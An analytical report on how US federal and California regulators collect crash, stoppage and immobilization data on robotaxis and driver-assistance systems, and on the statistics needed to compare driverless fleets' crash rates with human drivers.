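Consumer Reports (2026), the non-profit product-testing organization, backed the renewal but criticized the rule that manufacturers have to report only crashes they hear about, because a manufacturer that does not collect crash data from its cars has less to report. It pointed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford gathered data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month later from federal investigators. Consumer Reports wanted to require any manufacturer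 with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes.

Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association for carmakers and their suppliers, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver assistance, exempt ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and allow five business days instead of five calendar days. It also wanted to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. The association said it would support a national data repository that met its criteria and barred states and cities from requiring their own reports.

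NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It told critics of the notice rule that notice can come from any source, not just the car's data link. That does not answer Consumer Reports' objection, because a company that has not arranged to receive crash data can still wait until somebody tells it about a crash. The gap is much smaller for robotaxis, whose operators monitor their fleets closely.

NHTSA gave a stronger answer on the 30-second window. The window allows for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving, and shortening it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and said it would reconsider the window then. The Alliance had also asked for a formal rulemaking, arguing that driver assistance is now so common that the order will soon cover most new cars.

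NHTSA announced its decision on 26 May and sent the request to the budget office. Waymo, at least, continued to file reports. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15669* reproduces Waymo's report on a San Francisco crash in July 2026.

### What the reports cost

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from an average of 110 companies. Of these, 5,425 would be first reports of ADS crashes and 3,704 of driver-assistance crashes, and the rest would be updates. NHTSA assumes that each report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, and estimates the total at 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year. Its estimate for the previous version of the order was 31,319 hours.

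The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers NHTSA's estimate far too low because carmakers must check whether every crash they hear about qualifies. NHTSA's calculation does leave out this work. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules. Even if each took half an hour to check, the total would rise by only 9,000 hours a year, or about $1.1 million at NHTSA's average wage. Robotaxi operators also have less to check, since they know immediately whether their system was driving.

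NHTSA expects to read three-quarters of the reports in 15 minutes each and to spend two hours on each of the rest. That adds up to 6,582 hours, the work of about three full-time analysts, not counting any investigations.

### How California builds on the federal reports

The CPUC's staff first proposed a new collision report modelled on the DMV's form for test vehicles. Cruise suggested that companies instead send the CPUC the reports they already filed with NHTSA, and Waymo later supported the idea. San Francisco wanted more details, such as the ride number and the car's speed before the collision. The CPUC sided with Cruise because the federal reports were at least as detailed as the DMV's form and companies would not have to report the same crash twice.

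Companies with deployment permits must send the CPUC unredacted copies of their NHTSA reports for any crash in Period 1, 2 or 3, and state which type of permit the car was operating under. Companies in the pilot programme must do the same once they provide more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter. The CPUC could not get the same information from NHTSA, because federal law prevents NHTSA from giving confidential parts of the reports to state governments.

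The CPUC also requires companies to identify any related NHTSA report in their quarterly files on incidents and stoppage events, so its staff can tell whether a stalled car had just been in a crash.

Because the CPUC requires copies of federal crash reports, any loosening of the federal rules also weakens its own. When the CPUC adopted this requirement in November 2024, NHTSA's order covered every ADS crash and set a one-day deadline for the most serious. Since June 2025, the CPUC has received reports of the most serious crashes up to four days later than before and no longer receives copies for some minor crashes. The omitted crashes should still appear in the quarterly incident file, but the CPUC may have to wait months for them.

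Federal changes would affect the DMV less than the CPUC, because the DMV's own reporting duty would remain if the federal order ended, while the CPUC would depend on new instructions from its staff. Using the federal format also helps the DMV answer the complaint that companies face a different form in every state. NHTSA says it wants to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, but for now it encourages states to align their reporting with its own.

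### Reading one crash record

In January 2026, an SUV reversed into a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Daly City, just south of San Francisco. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13811* reproduces NHTSA's short published record of the crash.

The record lists the vehicle as a 2021 Jaguar I-Pace. NHTSA has the full identification number and can check whether the same car has crashed before. The public can also check, using the vehicle identifier that NHTSA adds to its spreadsheets. The published version gives the month in the date field and the time, 4:59 p.m., in the narrative, but omits the day and the street names. Waymo voluntarily publishes the date, location and zip code of its reported crashes on its website, so outsiders can fill in some of these gaps.

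The location field contains "San Francisco", but the narrative describes a crash in Daly City. Either Waymo or Platform Aeronaut may have made the error. Anyone using that field to count crashes by city would assign this one to the wrong city.

The speed field is 0 mph and the engagement field is "Verified Engaged", so the driving system was in control of a stationary car. According to the narrative, the car was queuing in a left-turn lane when the SUV directly ahead reversed into it. On this account the SUV's driver caused the crash, so an NHTSA analyst looking for software defects would probably spend only a few minutes on the report. The analyst would have more reason to ask about Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13510*, in which a Waymo car collided with another car while changing lanes at 15 mph.

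The severity field lists property damage and no reported injury, which means only that Waymo knew of no injury when it filed the report. For the July 2026 crash, the field is "Unknown".

Because the SUV struck the Waymo car, Waymo had to report the crash only if it expected the damage to exceed $1,000 or if the crash met one of the five-day triggers. If the crash met none of those triggers, Waymo either expected damage above $1,000 or reported the crash out of caution. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that even a small knock to a car covered in sensors can easily cost that much. The threshold may therefore exclude fewer robotaxi crashes than NHTSA intended.

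NHTSA cannot tell from the record whether the crash belongs to a pattern. Robotaxis may, for example, be hit more often because they stop in places or at distances that other drivers do not expect. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. To detect such a pattern, an analyst would need many similar records and the number of miles driven, but the 2025 threshold excludes the least costly crashes of this type. The form also has no fields for signal timing or traffic conditions, though a company can mention them in the narrative.

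### Why the counts are hard to compare

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. A company that reports twice as many crashes as another may be more dangerous or may have driven twice as far. In 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it refused, saying that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning system not designed to produce scorecards. NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates a company. That is good enough for finding defects, but anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere.

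There are also more reports than crashes, because each update appears as a new version of the original report and two companies with different information may both report the same crash. NHTSA's incident identifier groups these reports, but it can fail when a company omits the vehicle identification number or gets it wrong. Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes labelled driver assistance as an ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

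Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi usually sends its operator data straight away, while a carmaker may hear about a crash in a customer's car weeks later or never. The company that monitors its vehicles best can therefore look the most dangerous. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) accuses many companies of drastically underreporting. These differences in detection make comparisons between robotaxis and driver assistance especially unreliable. They should matter less between two robotaxi fleets, provided both companies report what they detect.

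Finally, the company writes the narrative about its own vehicle, and NHTSA publishes it without verifying it. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but NHTSA refused because it would delay the reports. That is sensible for an early-warning system, since investigators can check the facts later and evidence may disappear during a delay. NHTSA also compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. These sources are more likely to expose a crash that a company failed to report than a detail it left out. NHTSA knew about Cruise's October 2023 crash by the next day, but Cruise took a month to mention in a written crash report that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

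## What should be reported when no crash has happened?

A robotaxi can hold up an ambulance without hitting anything, and NHTSA's crash order would not require anyone to report it. By August 2023, San Francisco firefighters had written 55 reports of driverless cars obstructing them, according to SFMTA, San Francisco County Transportation Authority and San Francisco Planning's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). Some cars had blocked fire stations, and others had driven into emergency scenes or over hoses. The fire chief testified that a fire can double in size in one minute. Driverless cars also delay public transport. SFMTA, which runs the city's buses and light rail, warned that one train stuck for 15 minutes can make the whole system run late for hours.

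Events like these are also far more common than crashes, so a regulator that counts them can see a pattern much sooner. In eleven hours of the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars made more stops of two minutes or more than the total number of crashes all companies have reported in California since 2021. The CPUC hopes that details of citations and complaints will serve as "leading indicators" of trouble before someone gets hurt. But an event is only useful as a warning if it is connected with later harm, and the California DMV spent years collecting data on a type of event that was only weakly connected with it.

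### Disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California sent the DMV a yearly summary of how many miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often they had disengaged it, and why. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gave a figure that looked like a safety score.

One problem was that, unless the technology had failed, a takeover counted only if safety required it, and the company had to judge whether it did. Suppose a cyclist wobbles towards a test car and the driver takes over. The driver can't know whether the car would have slowed down by itself, and the company can decide afterwards that it would have. A company that counts every such case will look worse than one that assumes its software would have avoided the cyclist. A company could even improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

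Test conditions also differed. A company with 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on wide suburban roads would appear five times better than one with 50 in the same distance downtown, even if the second had better software. And the count gave every event equal weight. In October 2021, the driving system of a Pony.ai test car shut down because of rounding errors in its software, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. That shutdown would add one to the yearly total, the same as a driver taking over early and smoothly.

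Finally, commercial service was exempt from these reports. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, but the reports covered only the miles it drove under testing permits.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the California DMV says it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. It accepted the companies' argument that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The department describes the old rule as covering these precautionary takeovers, although the rule's definition mentioned only failures and safety needs. If the DMV and the companies read the definition differently, that is another reason to distrust comparisons between companies.

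### System failures, immobilizations and hard braking

The DMV now requires companies to report different events depending on whether a test driver is aboard. A company with a test driver aboard must file monthly reports of system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradations that stop the driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. A failure counts only if the test driver takes over in response. The company must give the time, coordinates and cause in language a non-technical person can understand. The California State Assembly's paper extends these reports to deployed vehicles, but a failure in a robotaxi with no test driver aboard could not meet the DMV's definition.

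This definition may leave out some of the takeovers that regulators most want to see. Suppose a test car drives towards a road flare because its software doesn't recognize flares, and the driver grabs the wheel. The company could argue that there was no malfunction because nothing broke. Under the old rule, the takeover would have counted because it was needed for safety. The California DMV's list of possible causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department wants a broader reading, but a company could still choose the narrow one.

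For vehicles with nobody at the wheel, in testing or in commercial service, the company must report immobilizations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when a person retrieves or drives the car. That person can be at the scene or drive remotely, and stops of any length count. The company must report how long the car stood there, what it tried before a human took over, and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. It must also report whether several of its cars were immobilized at the same time.

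Hard-braking reports apply to testing, with or without a safety driver, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking qualifies if the car is driving itself, slows at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). Half a second at 5 metres per second squared removes only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake harder or for longer to qualify. At 6 metres per second squared, half a second is enough.

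Regulators care about sudden braking because the driver behind may not stop in time. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly, which cites a study of crashes at intersections. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and caused such collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

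The DMV chose the 35-mile-per-hour limit because unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads and because it did not want reports of harmless manoeuvres. It also dropped a plan to make companies explain what led to each event, since that would require staff to review every case. Companies instead report the type of object that triggered the braking, as the driving system identified it. The department will therefore not learn whether the system identified the object correctly.

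The larger weakness is that the braking rule excludes commercial service, so the DMV will see sudden braking mainly in the fleets that carry the fewest passengers. Companies drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, less than a third of the distance Waymo now drives there in three months.

### How the CPUC defined a stoppage

When the CPUC began work on stalled cars in 2023, no California regulator required companies to report unplanned stops, as SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Joint Post Workshop Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2023) pointed out. CPUC staff proposed that companies report every time a car entered a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop.

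Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected to reporting stops in a minimal risk condition, arguing that the DMV requires cars to be able to make these stops and that many of them don't indicate a safety problem. The companies wanted to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve in person. San Francisco wanted a report whenever a car made an unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds and needed remote or in-person help. The city worried that each company would define a minimal risk condition differently. Steven Shladover, a researcher who spoke at the CPUC's workshop, favored counting every call a car made for human help.

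The companies also said collecting so much data would be expensive or infeasible. San Francisco replied that 920 of its transit vehicles already had a system that saves video after abrupt braking or a sharp turn, and that robotaxi companies surely used something similar.

The choice of definition greatly affected the numbers. In August 2023, Waymo told the CPUC it had counted 58 retrievals, which took an average of 10 minutes. San Francisco had logged almost 600 incidents in the year to June, but its figure also included Cruise's cars and erratic driving, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the city had heard of far more trouble than a count of retrievals would show, even though it knew only what residents and workers happened to report.

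The CPUC took a middle course in November 2024. Its definition of a stoppage event has three parts:

- The car has stopped while operating under a CPUC permit.
- It cannot proceed without outside assistance, which includes remote guidance.
- The stop lasts at least a set time.

The rules include remote help, as San Francisco wanted, but companies have to describe individual stops only if they last two minutes or more. Each quarter, companies also file monthly fleet totals for stops of 30 seconds or more, with the average and median time it took to get cars moving and the share of stopped cars that staff had to remove. They must also count every stop that needed help in person, however short. As with collision reports, small pilot services are exempt.

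Waiting at a red light, yielding or picking up a passenger does not count as a stop. But if the car then gets stuck, the stop includes the time it had already spent waiting. For example, if a car waits 70 seconds at a red light and then stands for another minute until a remote worker helps, the stop has lasted 130 seconds and needs its own report.

For each of these longer stops, the company gives the start and end times, the coordinates and how the stop ended. It must say whether the car blocked a travel lane, bike lane, crosswalk, intersection, transit vehicle or fire station, and whether it was within 7.5 feet of rail tracks. If staff went to the car, the company reports when it sent them and when they arrived. An analyst can use these times to tell whether the company was slow to send staff or the staff took a long time to get there.

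Waymo has a reasonable objection to the second part of the test. Waymo (2026) argued in its January filing on the blackout that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the car needed the help it received. Disengagements had the same problem, because companies had to judge what would have happened without a human. The CPUC could avoid this problem by counting every stop in which a car requested help and waited longer than the threshold. Software can log these stops without anyone judging whether the help was needed.

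The first filings, due on 1 May 2025, covered January to March and used a simpler rule to give companies time to set up their systems. The CPUC required them to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help, but did not require fleet totals. The full definition applied from April, so a fall in reported stops between the first and second quarters could come entirely from the change in definition. Waymo also claims confidentiality for its fleet-level stoppage data, which limits what outsiders can learn from the quarterly files.

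### Three stops under two definitions

The CPUC and the DMV would classify the following hypothetical stops differently. Each involves a robotaxi in paid, driverless passenger service.

| Stop | CPUC individual report | CPUC fleet totals | DMV immobilization report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car waits four minutes at a dark traffic signal until a remote worker confirms that it can go | Yes | Yes | No |
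| A car with no steering wheel stops in a traffic lane, and a remote driver moves it after 90 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car runs out of charge in a traffic lane, and a tow truck removes it after 25 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The car at the dark signal needs only advice, so the DMV gets no report even if the car blocks an intersection. In the second case a remote driver drives the car, so the stop counts as an immobilization no matter how short it is. The CPUC would see it only as part of a monthly total.

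On 4 July 2026, Waymo robotaxis idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie took the matter up with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The DMV had given companies 120 days after its April rules took effect to set up their reporting, so these breakdowns probably happened too early to be covered by the new immobilization reports.

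Neither agency's count measures how hard a car is to move. Police and firefighters have often moved stalled robotaxis using the controls inside, but they have to tow a vehicle that has no such controls. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that a fleet of such vehicles could cause much greater disruption in a blackout or an earthquake.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

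A substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But at about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the remote workers could answer them. Cars stood waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

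In over 96% of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo counted between noon and 11 p.m., the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders retrieved the car in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that officials at a city hearing in March put the number of retrievals at 63 or more. If the CPUC had adopted the companies' 2023 proposal, it would have received about 63 reports for that day. If the DMV's immobilization rule had been in force, it would have produced fewer reports, because some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

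The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during those hours, which means many of them must have stopped more than once. Waymo also cautioned that the total could include cars caught in ordinary congestion and so did not measure the company's effect on traffic. That is fair for some stops, but it does not excuse those at dark signals, where Waymo had designed its cars to wait until a remote worker answered.

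Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted, although the CPUC had asked. Duration matters because 1,593 stops of two minutes each would do much less harm than the same number of twenty-minute stops. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote workers it had for each car.

The worst harm came from a few cars. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Both agencies now ask on their forms whether a car blocked emergency crews, but the company fills in the forms. Waymo told the CPUC that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, and said only that it knew of two cars they had moved. To learn of the delayed ambulance, a regulator would have to compare the company's records with the city's.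 The city's 31 calls to Waymo that day would also be missing from the forms, because neither includes a question about how often dispatchers had to phone or how long they waited.

The CPUC was slow to get even the basic figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a public conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not disclose the number of stalled cars. It claimed confidentiality, then gave the total voluntarily on 30 January, two days before its routine quarterly report was due. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during the storm of November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Unless CPUC staff ask sooner, Waymo again has until the quarterly deadline, 1 February 2027, to report those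 stops.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) staff asked about its plans for such disruptions in May 2026, while reviewing its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested against the expansion, citing the blackout. Staff approved it in August and left the DMV to decide whether the cars could drive safely, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). But the DMV had already approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The stoppage count therefore had little influence on either approval, beyond prompting the CPUC's questions.

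### Citations and complaints

The CPUC also collects a record of each citation and complaint, because some problems don't involve a stop. For a citation, the company gives the law that the car allegedly broke, who issued the citation and whether the car was picking up or dropping off a passenger. It sorts complaints into types such as safety, lane blocking and wheelchair access. The file also covers claims of assault or harassment and any money the company paid to people involved.

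These records depend on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. A change in police priorities can raise or lower the number of citations even if the driving stays the same. The CPUC's list of fields has no entry for the notices of noncompliance that police can now write, so CPUC staff may need to tell companies whether to include them.

A measure can fail even when the company has all the data, as happened with pickups and drop-offs. The CPUC asks companies to report those made more than 18 inches from the kerb. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported none, and the figure was redacted in the public version of Waymo's report. The SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority believed that both companies usually stopped in the traffic lane, and suspected a problem with the definition. A city could check a figure like Cruise's by watching a few dozen pickups.

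### Interference with emergency crews

NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned meetings with developers by the end of the month to find solutions.

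In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency means that a system's design or performance is not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. The DMV's system-failure reports could easily miss this weakness because they depend on a malfunction or degradation.

Morrison's letter did not identify any incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many NHTSA had found or whether they were becoming more common. The agency's crash order does not provide a count either. Without regular reports, NHTSA will find it hard to tell whether the companies' solutions are working. Representative Mullin's bill would help by adding unplanned stops to federal reporting.

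Even California's reports would not cover a car that drives through an emergency scene or a closed road without stopping. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). If a car enters a construction zone and keeps moving, that counts as neither a stoppage event nor an immobilization, so the DMV has to learn of it from the police, the public or the company.

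## How much data does it take to test a safety claim?

A regulator can use reports of stalled cars and blocked ambulances to find problems with a service, but the main argument for driverless fleets is that they will crash less often than human drivers. Testing that claim requires a count of crashes, the number of miles driven (the exposure), and a human crash rate for comparison (the benchmark). NHTSA collects crash reports but not mileage. The benchmark has to come from the same places and types of road, and count the same kinds of crash.

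### Turning crashes into a rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It counted two Waymo crashes in 555,000 driverless miles in Austin in 2024. That is 3.60 crashes per million miles, 3% higher than the rate of 3.48 for human drivers.

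Two crashes are too few to support that conclusion. Analysts usually assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the true rate is r and the fleet drives n miles, the chance of exactly k crashes is:

(rn)^k × e^(−rn) / k!

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many crashes as the fleet had, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be the same chance of seeing as few or fewer. For Waymo's two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, the interval runs from 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles, so its cars could have been crashing anywhere from an eighth as often as human drivers to almost four times as often.

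In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues counted 25 Waymo crashes in 16 million miles, or 1.56 per million miles. The confidence interval is 1.01 to 2.30, just below the human rate of 2.40. Waymo's rate was probably lower than the human rate, but the reduction could have been anywhere from 4% to 58%.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported an injury-crash rate there 84% below the human benchmark, so the 2024 result was probably mostly noise.

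### Deaths and the rule of three

If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 2.996. After n miles without a death, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Higher confidence requires a larger factor than 3. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses values from 2.99 up to 9.21, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

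As human driving gets safer, a fleet needs more miles to show that it is better. At the often-cited US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need 3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million, or 250 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives the latest full-year estimate, 1.10 for 2025, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of only 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but first quarters usually have lower rates than full years.

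*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that testing a safety claim against the death rate of that time would take 275 million miles. It concluded that companies could not drive far enough to prove their cars safe before releasing them. Waymo has now covered nearly that distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, but largely by running a public service.

The national rate is not quite the right benchmark because it measures deaths, while a fleet's record includes each of its vehicles involved in a fatal crash, and such crashes often involve several vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. This rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles is twice the national death rate, so a fleet would need only half as many miles to test the claim.

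The table applies the same calculation to other outcomes. Each figure is the distance after which the 95% upper bound on the fleet's rate would fall below the human rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Source of the rate | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed with two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues | 0.7 million | 1.6 million |
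| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | Waymo | 0.8 million | 1.7 million |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | Waymo | 1.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | Waymo | 14 million | 30 million |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash | 0.022 | Teoh and colleagues | 136 million | 286 million |
| Person killed, national rate | 0.011 | NHTSA | 272 million | 572 million |

Companies have reported two deaths in automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA since 2021, according to the California State Assembly. If those were separate crashes and both involved Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo would have had two fatal crashes, compared with about six expected at the human rate. Waymo would still be about 15 million miles short of the 286 million in the table. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatal crashes separately, and for now it groups them with serious injuries.

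The table also assumes that the fleet is much safer than human drivers. If it is only slightly safer, its death rate will be close to theirs, and telling the two apart will take far more driving. A fleet whose true rate is r, compared with a human rate of h, needs roughly 2.7 × r ÷ (h − r)² miles for an even chance of passing the test. Against the national death rate, a fleet that is 50% safer needs about 490 million miles, one that is 20% safer needs 4.9 billion, and one that is 10% safer needs 22 billion. At the roughly 200 million miles a year that Waymo was driving in early 2026, 4.9 billion miles would take about 25 years.

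If cars were only marginally safer than human drivers, nobody could confirm from crash records that they caused fewer deaths until long after their release. This is a problem for a common argument for early deployment, which is that releasing such cars would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument may be correct, and Waymo cites supporting modelling by RAND, the research organization that published Kalra and Paddock's study.

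Some researchers try to reduce the number of miles needed by counting other evidence, such as simulations and track tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts with a stated level of confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, then calculates how many death-free miles would support a safety claim, and how many more the fleet would need after a death. This is a reasonable way to use such evidence, but the result depends on the starting confidence, which a company and its regulator may disagree about.

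### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Over 271.3 million miles, it had about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, including people outside its cars. That is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected at the human crash rate. It had about 80 crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, also 82% fewer than the expected 437, and about three that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

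The reduction varies a lot by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down into 11 crash types. The injury result has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

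The serious-injury figure is less certain than the others. Waymo starts with crashes it reported as serious or fatal, then requests the police reports to confirm the injury. If it can't get a police report in time, it records the outcome as unknown. But even if Waymo had missed three serious-injury crashes, its count would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

### The insurance institute's study

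Teoh and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They started with 1,692 reports companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 241, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, the system wasn't driving, or there was no real crash, such as when a parking barrier touched a car.

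The three researchers then read the remaining 736 narratives. For each, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over 50 million miles.

That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

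The results for individual crash types are much weaker. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended the other vehicle only twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. They were hit from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower, but the confidence interval includes no difference. With three cyclist crashes, Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Data from more miles can resolve this kind of uncertainty, and Waymo's larger dataset has since shown 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

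This is the best outside check on Waymo so far, but it still relies on the company's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. The data on human drivers came from state crash databases and federal mileage statistics, which Waymo does not control.

### What is wrong with the federal data

Much of the study's work was correcting problems in the reporting system's data, and the study calls the method of coding narratives unsustainable as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's announcement of the results, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

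Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark the best record for each crash, use the same injury scale and crash-type codes as its other databases, and stop companies from redacting whole narratives. They also want companies to replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard descriptions, like a scratched bumper or broken glass. They say the form should state who was driving just before impact, and whether a remote worker was controlling the car or only advising it. They would also require companies to report their mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

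Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that NHTSA's incident identifier missed only five pairs of duplicate reports among 2,668 incidents. Jang also used a language model to apply a test similar to the institute's to the narratives. It classified 27% of them as possibly reportable to police, close to the institute's 22%.

But the model's output tended to follow the companies' accounts of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the reported points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Human readers may be more careful, but they start from the same narratives. Automation can speed up the reading, but regulators will still need structured fields and evidence that the companies did not write.

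### How a benchmark can mislead

NHTSA estimates that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate that it uses as a benchmark. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. However, the reductions for airbag crashes and serious injuries are just as large or larger, and Waymo makes no such correction for them.

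Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have an injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate about 1.3. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. The two estimates also cover different areas. Waymo uses the county and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's approach matches its service more closely, but it also makes Waymo look better.

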